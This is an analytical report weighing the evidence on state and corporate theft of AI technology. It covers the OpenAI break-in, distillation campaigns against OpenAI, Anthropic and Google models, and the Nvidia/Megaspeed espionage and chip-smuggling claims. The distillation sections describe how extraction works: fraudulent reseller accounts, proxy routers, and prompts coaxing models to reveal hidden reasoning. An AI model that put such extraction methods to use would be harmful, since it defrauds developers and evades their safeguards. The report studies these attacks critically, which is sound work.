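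After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said that OpenAI's stated reason was a leak of other information, but that its real motive was political. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal and disputed many of his later claims. His memo is an informed employee's opinion of OpenAI's defences, but it isn't evidence that China was behind this break-in.

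The public heard nothing about the break-in for more than a year, and then only because two people talked to a reporter.

### Employees who leave for a competitor

AI companies have also accused each other of theft in court, usually without suggesting that a state was involved. In 2017 Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, sued Uber over Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving. Uber settled in 2018 by giving Waymo Uber shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft.

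In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok model shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had described misconduct by its former employees but none by OpenAI. The judge allowed xAI to amend the complaint.

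These suits show that money and ambition are enough to explain an insider theft, but they can't establish what share of insider thefts involve a state, because a Californian company can sue a nearby competitor far more easily than a foreign intelligence service.

### How questions become training data

Most of what developers have publicly reported since 2025 concerns distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token of the teacher's answer. For an answer of *T* tokens, the quantity to minimise is

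loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token *T*)],

where each p is the probability that the student gives to that token after reading the question and the preceding tokens.

NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train an Alibaba model.

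The teacher model can also score the student's attempts at a task, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Or the teacher can write thousands of new tasks for the student to practise on. The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because a student learns more from a worked solution than from an answer alone, so some developers hide most of their models' reasoning. Distillers try to get around this by prompting the model to write out the steps behind a finished answer, but the result may be only a plausible reconstruction.

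The student model has its own weights and learns mainly from what the questions covered. Distillers don't get the teacher's training code, and they still need a decent model to start from and chips to train it on. Reuters concluded that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, though it can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper model.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported

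In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 that nearly matched the best American models at a much lower reported cost. OpenAI soon said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. According to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, OpenAI made a firmer accusation in February 2026, telling a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI also described Chinese companies using "third-party routers", intermediaries that hide where requests come from.

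OpenAI's claim has some support, though less than the number of people repeating it suggests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, cites Microsoft researchers who in 2024 saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. It also cites David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who spoke of "substantial evidence". But Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and was watching the same service, and Sacks may have relied on what the two companies told him.

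On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

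The total is divided unevenly among the three companies. MiniMax allegedly accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for over 150,000, or about 1 percent. The total therefore shows little about how much any one company gained. Even DeepSeek's share could have done harm, since the Shanghai researchers used fewer than 11,000 examples.

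Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution, but the evidence it described varies by case. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Those would be strong clues if outsiders could see them. For MiniMax, it cited technical details of the requests and their infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans. It also said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That is weaker evidence of distillation than it sounds, because any heavy user might switch to a better model on the day it appears.

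The number of exchanges can't distinguish distillation from ordinary work either. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 engineers at a company used Claude as a programming assistant for 100 days, and that the software sent 260 requests per engineer each day:

500 × 100 × 260 = 13 million.

Anthropic's better evidence of distillation is the pattern it described, in which hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill, though it published only one approximate example of such a prompt. It also said that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed other customers' requests with the distillation traffic. Those customers' use would still break Anthropic's rules if they were in China, but it wouldn't be distillation, so the totals depend on how well Anthropic separated the two.

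Google's report of the same month, summarised in SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026), was less alarming. Google found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, and said its systems recognised the activity as it happened. It attributed the frequent extraction attempts to private companies and researchers. It had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the skilled, usually state-backed groups that security companies track, though some of these groups used Gemini to research targets and write code. The espionage campaign of 2025, in which a state-linked group used Claude to break into other organisations, was also misuse of a model rather than theft of one.

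Google said in February 2026 that it had seen no direct state attacks. This statement deserves extra weight because Google was warning about theft and had little reason to play down the threat. But Google could report only what it had detected, and the statement doesn't cover anything that happened later.

### The later counts

In June 2026 Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. In September Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures for five of them. The last column shows each total divided by the length of the period.

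| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

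If these figures are right, DeepSeek's accounts sent more requests on an average day in July than Anthropic had reported for the company's whole campaign in February. But if Anthropic chose the busiest two weeks, that average may exaggerate DeepSeek's usual rate.

The periods covered by the two Alibaba figures overlap in May and June. Even if all of the first 28.8 million exchanges fell in those months, the second figure includes more than 122 million others. Either these came after the period in Anthropic's letter, in which case the accusation did not stop Alibaba, or Anthropic had not yet connected the accounts to Alibaba when it wrote to the senators, in which case its first count was far too low.

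On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Accusations from two competitors, each based on its own records, are better evidence than an accusation from one, even though both would benefit if Moonshot lost access to American models.

### What the US government added

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent government departments a memorandum, NSTM-4, on distillation. He wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models. Asia Times quotes him as saying that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He promised that the government would share intelligence with American companies and explore ways to hold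 the distillers accountable, but The Next Web reports that the memorandum came without sanctions.

It is hard to tell how far the government's accusation counts as a second source, independent of Anthropic. The "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" Kratsios mentioned may be Anthropic's 24,000, and Anthropic had said in February that it was passing technical details to the authorities. The government may also have had intercepted messages or informants, but if so, it has not published what they revealed.

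Some newspapers made the claim sound much worse. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) blamed China instead of foreign companies and called distillation espionage. The article also described foreigners "cracking into" American networks to extract models, whereas Kratsios had described people using proxy accounts to query a service that the developers sell to the public.

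On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed the American models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had each targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

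The agencies were much more cautious about the Chinese government's role. They said the campaigns had "likely" taken place with its awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). If they used "likely" as American intelligence analysts are supposed to, they thought there was a 55 to 80 percent chance that Beijing knew. Knowing about the campaigns and doing nothing to stop them would put Beijing at "state-ignored" on Healey's spectrum, well short of directing or paying for them.

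Reuters found documents showing that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers. This would be stronger evidence of state involvement if officials had also encouraged the use of fake accounts, but a government can promote distillation without approving of fraud.

The clearest evidence of a state role concerns much smaller projects. In the summer of 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* reports that one came from Unit 96941 of the Chinese military, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare. Its researchers used GPT-3.5, an already old OpenAI model, to summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries for use inside military networks. In this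 case a state body did the distilling itself, and its own researchers described it in print. However, a tool for summarising code is far less capable than a copy of a frontier model would be.

### The replies, and what to call it

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to OpenAI's February accusation. Its researchers told the reviewers of their R1 paper, published in *Nature* in 2025, that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included some AI-written text. Moonshot denied the Trump administration's allegation that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and credited its own innovations.

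China's embassy in Washington called the April memorandum's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and China's commerce ministry called the September accusations "groundless and legally unsound". Both would probably have denied the accusations whether or not they were true. Chinese officials were more informative in private talks with the US Commerce Department in July. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

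The law on distillation is unsettled, since distillers use a service that the developer sells. Just Security's article calls it a "novel question" whether a model's answers can be trade secrets, and suggests that unauthorised access through fake credentials might be a more direct charge. Regardless of how it is classified legally, opening accounts under false names to get around a ban is dishonest.

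Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their models on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint beside the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This is a fair point about who deserves sympathy, but it has no bearing on whether the Chinese companies did what Anthropic alleges.

### How much distillation helped

Anthropic wrote that the Chinese laboratories' progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities they had extracted from American models. The three agencies made a stronger claim by using the word "core". Neither claim follows from the number of requests, because a million questions might improve a model a great deal or hardly at all. Even Just Security's article, which calls for punishing the companies, concedes that the benefit is hard to measure from outside.

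A proper measurement would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the American models' answers and one without. Only the Chinese developers could run that experiment, and they have no reason to publish the result.

Outsiders may get a rough test of how much these companies depend on distillation. In October 2026 Anthropic said that, in early results, new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, their next models should fall further behind the best American ones. The test won't be conclusive, because the companies may have stored earlier answers or turned to other developers' models. They could also buy other people's conversations with the models, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes as much harder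 to block.

Other parts of the accusations are also only partly open to checking:

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A named laboratory controlled the accounts | Whether the timing fits its public releases | Payment records, internet addresses and details of the requests |
| The requests were for distillation | Very little | The full set of prompts and how Anthropic sorted them |
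| The answers went into a particular model | Whether the model repeats another's phrases or mistakes, though it could have picked these up from the web | The laboratory's training data |
| State bodies benefited | Published papers, patents and military purchasing contracts | The intelligence behind "likely" |

Anthropic could let an independent researcher examine a random sample of the disputed accounts, with customers' details removed, and report how many showed the pattern Anthropic described. This could narrow the gap in the evidence without revealing anything that would help distillers.

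### What the developers stand to gain

Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. It argued that Chinese progress had wrongly made the controls look ineffective, because much of that progress came from American models, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. The second argument is weak because sending questions to a model requires accounts and money, and although training on the answers does take chips, it can take far fewer than training a model from scratch. Reuters concluded nearly the opposite, that distillation could undercut the controls by letting Chinese developers get more from the chips they have.

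A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai also noted that Anthropic tied its accusations to the case for chip controls. This is a reason to discount Anthropic's claims about what distillation achieved, on which its policy argument depends. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the accounts it reported existed. Inventing them would be risky, because Anthropic said other companies had seen the same activity in some cases, and those companies could contradict it.

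The developers have other interests too. Chinese competitors sell similar services for less, and Congress is considering a bill that would help against them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in April. It would list companies that extract capabilities from American models and authorise sanctions on them. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls don't cover the practice. But her article also shows why the disclosures could hurt Anthropic. The company is preparing to sell shares, and investors may be put off by learning that competitors can copy some of its product by asking it questions.

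Anthropic's assessment of the danger has changed as well. In June 2024 its president, Daniela Amodei, told The New York Times that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if someone else got hold of the company's latest technology. In February 2026 the company wrote that even distilled models, which only partly imitate the original, created "significant national security risks" because they were unlikely to keep its safeguards. Claude became much more capable between the two statements, which could justify the change, but so did the Chinese models that compete with it.

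Developers have less to gain from reporting a break-in than from reporting distillation. When they announce distillation, they blame a foreign competitor and support a request for government help. Announcing a break-in, which OpenAI decided against doing in 2023, mainly tells customers that the developer's security failed. The public record therefore probably includes a larger share of the distillation that developers detect than of the intrusions they detect.

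## Claims from unnamed officials: the Nvidia and Megaspeed case

Unlike accusations from AI developers, claims about intelligence operations often come from unnamed officials describing documents that nobody outside the government can read. In October 2026 The New York Times, citing such sources, reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, was collecting information for Beijing. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, and was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). By 3 December prosecutors had announced no charges against Alice Huang, Jensen Huang, Megaspeed or Nvidia.

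### From the first report to the hearings

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud company with state-backed investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It put Nvidia chips in data centres in South-East Asia and rented their computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals could be legal at the time, but it was illegal to send the most advanced chips on to China.

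The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Late that year one of its officials visited the company's Malaysian data centre and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, as if ready to be shipped elsewhere. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its sales records. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* gives these 2025 dates in its summary of a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments.

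The Times published the spying claim on 29 October 2026. China's embassy in Washington called it part of a campaign of "groundless smears and slanders". Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said it had hired outside lawyers to investigate. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's dealings with the company were "normal and not unusual", according to Financial Express' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls Megaspeed ties 'Normal' after spy allegations*.

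On 7 November, Barnes, Mickle and colleagues reported in the Times article *China's top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia's Jensen Huang* that a memo had circulated among senior officials that spring. The memo cited intelligence that China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) had recruited Alice Huang to collect information on Jensen Huang. A day later the Times reported that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had overseen the memo's drafting, and the Financial Times ran a similar story, according to Political Wire's *Rubio Flagged Nvidia CEO's Ties to Chinese Spy* (2026).

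Nvidia's board appointed an independent committee to look for harm to company secrets or national security, and said it had no reason so far to believe there had been any. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. His resignation is poor evidence for the spying claim, because the reports about him also covered personal conduct unrelated to China. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* that President Trump then lobbied for Huang's return, and that the board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November.

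On 1 December Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours in a closed session with leaders of two House committees. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified the next day. On 3 December Huang told a public Senate hearing that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

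### Who stands behind each claim

The reports mix claims that someone has put a name to with claims that nobody has.

| Standing of the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Admitted by Jensen Huang, as a lawmaker relayed his testimony | He had a relationship with Alice Huang; some American AI chips have reached China in breach of export rules |
| Officially stated | Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024; Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025; the Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation of it |
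| Reported from unnamed sources | Alice Huang had contact with people linked to the MSS; a memo described her as recruited; American agencies disagree about what she was |
| Unverified | She passed on Nvidia's secrets; she changed American policy; her network moved 240,000 restricted chips to China |

Even the first row is hard to verify, because the House session was closed and the lawmakers had not yet released the transcript. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who attended, said Huang acknowledged that some American chips had been diverted but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

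Several weeks earlier, some newspapers had reported that Huang had admitted the relationship. They relied on a message he sent to employees on 8 November, in which he said he had been unfaithful to his wife. The quoted passages did not name anyone, and on 25 November Reuters still noted that he had not confirmed a relationship with Alice Huang. The newspapers turned out to be right about the relationship, but they had presented an unnamed source's claim as his confession.

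Official statements can be self-serving too. The joint statement praised the commerce secretary and the attorney general by name, two days after a senator had accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed. The statement's dates are probably reliable, because Nvidia could have contradicted them. But they are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's first response to the Times in October 2026, when its spokesman said Megaspeed was like any other regional customer. By the government's account, Nvidia had refused to sell to Megaspeed for 16 months. Nvidia may have stopped selling only as a precaution after investigators asked for its records, but someone who read only the October response would not have known that anything was wrong.

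### Was she an agent?

An intelligence officer works for a spy agency, while an asset is an outsider who gives it information or other help. Someone can also be in touch with an agency without being either.

In late November, five people told Reuters that senior officials were still debating which description fitted Alice Huang. According to Reuters' *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return*, the officials agreed on the underlying facts, including her contact with people associated with the MSS, but disagreed on how to interpret them.

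| Source of the view | View | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | The intelligence does not show that she is an officer or an asset | Unnamed sources |
| CIA | The reporting does not clearly show that she had sensitive national security information or passed it to China, but new evidence may emerge | Unnamed sources |
| Rubio's memo | The MSS had recruited her, potentially as an asset | Unnamed sources |
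| Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | It is unclear whether she was an asset | Public statement |
| Todd Blanche, attorney general | Investigators have not reached a conclusion | Public statement |

The CIA's analysis includes an innocent, or at least less sinister, explanation for the contact. China legally requires its citizens to cooperate with its intelligence services, so an executive who handled billions of dollars of American chips might have had little choice about talking to them.

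That explanation helps show how officials can accept the same facts and reach very different conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they all start with a 10 percent chance that she was an asset, and that an asset would have this kind of contact 90 percent of the time. An official who thinks 60 percent of comparable Chinese executives have such contact anyway gets a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the chance to about 14 percent. An official who thinks only 5 percent do gets a ratio of 18 and a chance of about 67 percent. The disagreement may therefore be mostly about how common such contact is in Chinese business, and more intercepts showing the same kind of contact wouldn't settle it.

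The Times, the Financial Times and CNN all ran stories about the intelligence, but their sources may all have read the same memo, which could make this circular reporting. Together, the stories make it very likely that the memo exists, but they are much weaker evidence that it was right. CNN's story also described disagreement among officials.

The sources probably had their own reasons for talking. Newsroom America's *Newsweek Reports White House Rift Over China Tech* (2026) repeats a claim Newsweek took from The Washington Post that Rubio rewrote a CIA assessment in stronger language, knowing it would leak. He reportedly did so because he and other officials wanted to end Huang's influence over Trump. The claim has passed through three outlets and rests on sources who may dislike Rubio. If it is true, the memo and the CIA's reporting are one source, and the stronger wording is Rubio's judgement.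 The people who described the FBI's doubts to Reuters may also have had a motive, since those doubts made the reinstatement two days earlier look reasonable.

Officials had not debated these views with each other before Huang lost his job. The National Security Council, which is supposed to organise such debates, held no cabinet-level meetings about him and Nvidia, two people told Reuters.

Alice Huang probably had contact with Chinese intelligence, because even the officials who doubt that she was an asset accept that she did. It is unclear whether she was recruited, though some coverage is more definite. On 2 December, a week after the Reuters report, the Times again wrote that intelligence officials "had determined" that she had provided information to the MSS. Reporters have not been able to reach Huang, so there is no public account from her.

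### Did she pass on secrets?

An asset may have nothing useful to pass on. The first Times article said it was unclear what information she had given Beijing or how valuable it was. Nobody has publicly identified a stolen document since.

She had an opportunity to access Jensen Huang's devices. According to Meeks, Huang testified that he had left his phone and other devices in a room with her but had no reason to believe that anyone had done anything to them. He might not have noticed, however, since a competent spy would try to leave no trace. A forensic examination of the devices might reveal more. Huang also testified that he had regularly deleted correspondence on messaging apps, so part of the record may be gone.

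Nvidia said customers like Megaspeed received "ordinary business information" and no sensitive trade secrets. This may well be true of the company's formal dealings, but it doesn't cover what its chief executive might say in private. He would be more likely to let slip plans, prices or his impressions of Trump's thinking than the details of a chip's design. Such remarks could still be valuable to a government negotiating over export controls.

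The board's early statement adds little because its committee had barely started work. The share price also depended on the chief executive the board was judging. Trump told CNBC that board members were easy to convince once Nvidia's shares began to fall.

### Did she influence policy?

The people who described the memo to the Times said that the MSS wanted to learn about American chips and "potentially influence" Nvidia to push for sales of its best chips to China. Nvidia pushed for more sales, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to allow exports of the H200, but these events alone do not show that the MSS influenced Nvidia.

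But Jensen Huang had a commercial reason to lobby for access to China, one of the world's largest markets, and he had long opposed a ban on selling advanced chips there. He would almost certainly have lobbied whether or not Alice Huang encouraged him, so his lobbying is almost no evidence that she influenced him (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also had his own argument for sales, that they would make China dependent on American suppliers. Better evidence of influence would be a change in Jensen Huang's position that followed her advice, or messages in which she reported her progress to Beijing.

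Teter's testimony came closest. According to Meeks, Teter said that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang, during his trip to China with Trump, for a job handling Nvidia's government relations there. Meeks complained that Jensen Huang had not mentioned this in his testimony. A spy would want such a job, but so would a well-connected businesswoman who had left her company. No report suggests that she got it.

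### Did restricted chips reach China?

In this case, outsiders can check some of the evidence without relying on intelligence officials, because servers have serial numbers. Chinese companies had pledged AI servers as collateral for loans, and the loan filings described the machines. Zhao, Wee and colleagues, in *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, compared the serial numbers with records on the manufacturers' websites. They found nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at three companies connected to Alice Huang or her family. Most contained H100 or H200 chips, and 28 contained the banned Blackwell chips.

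The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* explains that Bloomberg used similar filings to identify a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to her. A borrower might exaggerate its collateral, but an invented serial number is unlikely to match the right model in a manufacturer's warranty database. The filings make it very likely that restricted chips reached China.

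They are much weaker evidence of who sent the equipment. Neither newspaper could establish how the Blackwell equipment got into the country. Supermicro, which made some of the servers, said it did no business with the companies. In an earlier set of filings, Bloomberg traced 22 Dell servers to Aperia Cloud Services, another Singapore company, according to Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*. Those filings did not show whether Alice Huang took part in buying the chips.

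Jensen Huang said in October that Nvidia had checked all of Megaspeed's installations and counted every chip. A count shows where the chips were that day, and it can't include chips that Nvidia doesn't know about. Trade records suggest that Megaspeed and its affiliates kept buying Nvidia products in 2026, often through intermediaries. By December Huang's claim was narrower. He told senators that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them to China, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That could be true even if customers had diverted many chips.

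On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to sell it American chips. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the reason was a risk of diversion. The department didn't have to prove that chips had been diverted. It listed six other companies at the same time, including a unit of Alibaba, which called the decision "erroneous".

### Where the figure of 240,000 chips comes from

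The best-known number in the case is an estimate by The Information, an American technology publication. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* reports it as at least 240,000 chips, worth about $7.5 billion, since 2023. That is $31,250 per chip, a plausible price for an H100, so the two figures probably come from one calculation and aren't independent evidence.

The published parts of the estimate add up as follows:

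$4.6 billion (Megaspeed) + $2 billion (Speedmatrix) + $0.9 billion (the remainder) = $7.5 billion.

The rest is presumably chips that Shanghai Century Litong, a related Chinese company, bought from other sources. The largest item seems to be the value of Megaspeed's imports, which NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* traces to Bloomberg's review of trade records. Megaspeed had data centres in South-East Asia, so its imports there don't show that it smuggled chips to China. NextShark also reports that Megaspeed owns Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, so the total may count some chips twice.

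Despite its headline, EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) makes clear the account's main weakness, that it did not establish how much equipment physically reached China. The network supplied Chinese companies with either chips or access to the chips' computing power. Other outlets left out this distinction, including Tom's Hardware, whose *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* says that Huang helped move 240,000 banned chips into the country.

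The Times found 400 servers in the loan filings. If each holds eight chips, a common arrangement, they hold about 3,200 in all, or 1.3 percent of the 240,000. The true number in China could be far higher, because companies don't pledge every server for a loan, but the public evidence covers only thousands of chips there.

### What the attorney general's assessment rested on

Before the board reinstated Jensen Huang, Blanche told Trump and Vice President JD Vance that he had no evidence that Huang posed a risk to national security. Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026), citing unnamed people, reports that the Justice Department had not formally investigated Huang and that Blanche relied instead on its continuing investigations of two Nvidia customers, Megaspeed and Supermicro. Those investigations had found no evidence that Huang was acting for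 China or had knowingly transferred sensitive technology. Blanche's conclusion could change as they continued.

The investigators were looking into customers' shipments, and Nvidia was not a target. They might still have come across evidence against it, but Nvidia itself supplied some of the documents and interviews. Suppose they had a 30 percent chance of finding evidence if Huang had knowingly helped China. Finding none would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which would lower a starting probability of 10 percent that he had to only about 7 percent.

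The assessment is even less informative about Alice Huang. She could have been an asset and learned things from him without his knowing it or breaking any law. Blanche had said after the resignation that the FBI was looking into reports that she was a spy but had reached no conclusion. Trump's public assurance that Huang was no threat therefore went beyond the evidence his attorney general reportedly had.

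The missing investigation is a fair reason to criticize the process, as Steve Cash, a former CIA officer, did when he called it "alarming", but it isn't evidence against Jensen Huang. Two people told Reuters that the intelligence on Alice Huang contained nothing that would justify a counterintelligence investigation of him. The original Times article said officials briefing Trump in 2025 had not believed that he knew about her alleged role. Some senior officials later doubted that assessment, but the article did not say they had new evidence.

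Jensen Huang testified that the government never warned him about Alice Huang in a defensive briefing. A law enforcement official told Reuters that the FBI had given Nvidia's leaders at least two briefings on Chinese espionage. It is unclear whether those briefings mentioned her or whether he attended, so both accounts could be true.

Congress may eventually learn more, because its committees can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, but so far their members have mostly added opinions. In her opening statement on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about smuggling and cited chips "reportedly popping up" in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She was repeating newspaper reports, so her statement is not further evidence that the chips were there.

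### Smuggling cases with charges or admissions

Several chip smuggling cases have stronger sources. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, admitted using his company, Hao Global, to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China, according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*. Federal agents also arrested two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Prosecutors said the chips went to an American warehouse, where people replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Hsu's admission is strong evidence of his own role, but it doesn't prove the accusations against Yuan and Gong.

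In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men tied to Supermicro, including one of its co-founders, over an alleged scheme to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Supermicro said it was cooperating. The case is at an earlier stage than Hsu's, but unlike the claim that Alice Huang was a spy, it rests on a specific accusation that the defendants can contest in court.

The October arrest of Greg Lui, the California businessman accused of smuggling servers to China, shows that official announcements also need careful reading. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official goes beyond the smuggling charge and says Lui allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". Prosecutors may be able to convict him without proving who the final buyer was, so a conviction wouldn't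 necessarily confirm the official's claim.

Prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six such investigations under the Trump administration, by the government's count in November. Chinese buyers pay well for smuggled chips, so people have a reason to smuggle them without direction from an intelligence service. Even if investigators prove that Alice Huang's companies diverted chips, that would be only weak evidence that she was also a spy.

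## What the episodes imply for the theft of frontier model weights

None of the cases so far involves the theft of a frontier developer's model weights, so people who cite them as a warning about weights are arguing by analogy. The cases are good evidence that states will try to steal weights, because they show what states want and how long they are willing to work for it. They are almost no evidence that a state has already succeeded, because showing that would take evidence about the particular theft.

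### Whether it has happened

Public records up to early December 2026 don't seem to show a state stealing a frontier developer's unreleased weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, found no confirmed public case of weight theft by anyone as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since.

Model weights have leaked before. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online soon after Meta had begun giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Both leaks came from outsiders who had the developer's permission to hold a copy, and nobody has reported that a state was involved.

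Intruders linked to states have also broken into companies that are now important in AI. Google announced in January 2010 that an attack from China had taken some of its intellectual property, and Microsoft said in March 2024 that a group linked to Russian intelligence had gained access to some of its source code. Neither company reported losing an AI model.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models. It attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities "extracted from American models", which apparently refers to distillation. None of its five findings is about stolen weights. The committee chairmen were warning about Chinese AI and would have had strong reason to publicise a theft if they knew of one and were free to discuss it. But the report also has a classified annex, so its public findings are only modest evidence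 that they knew of none.

### How much the silence is worth

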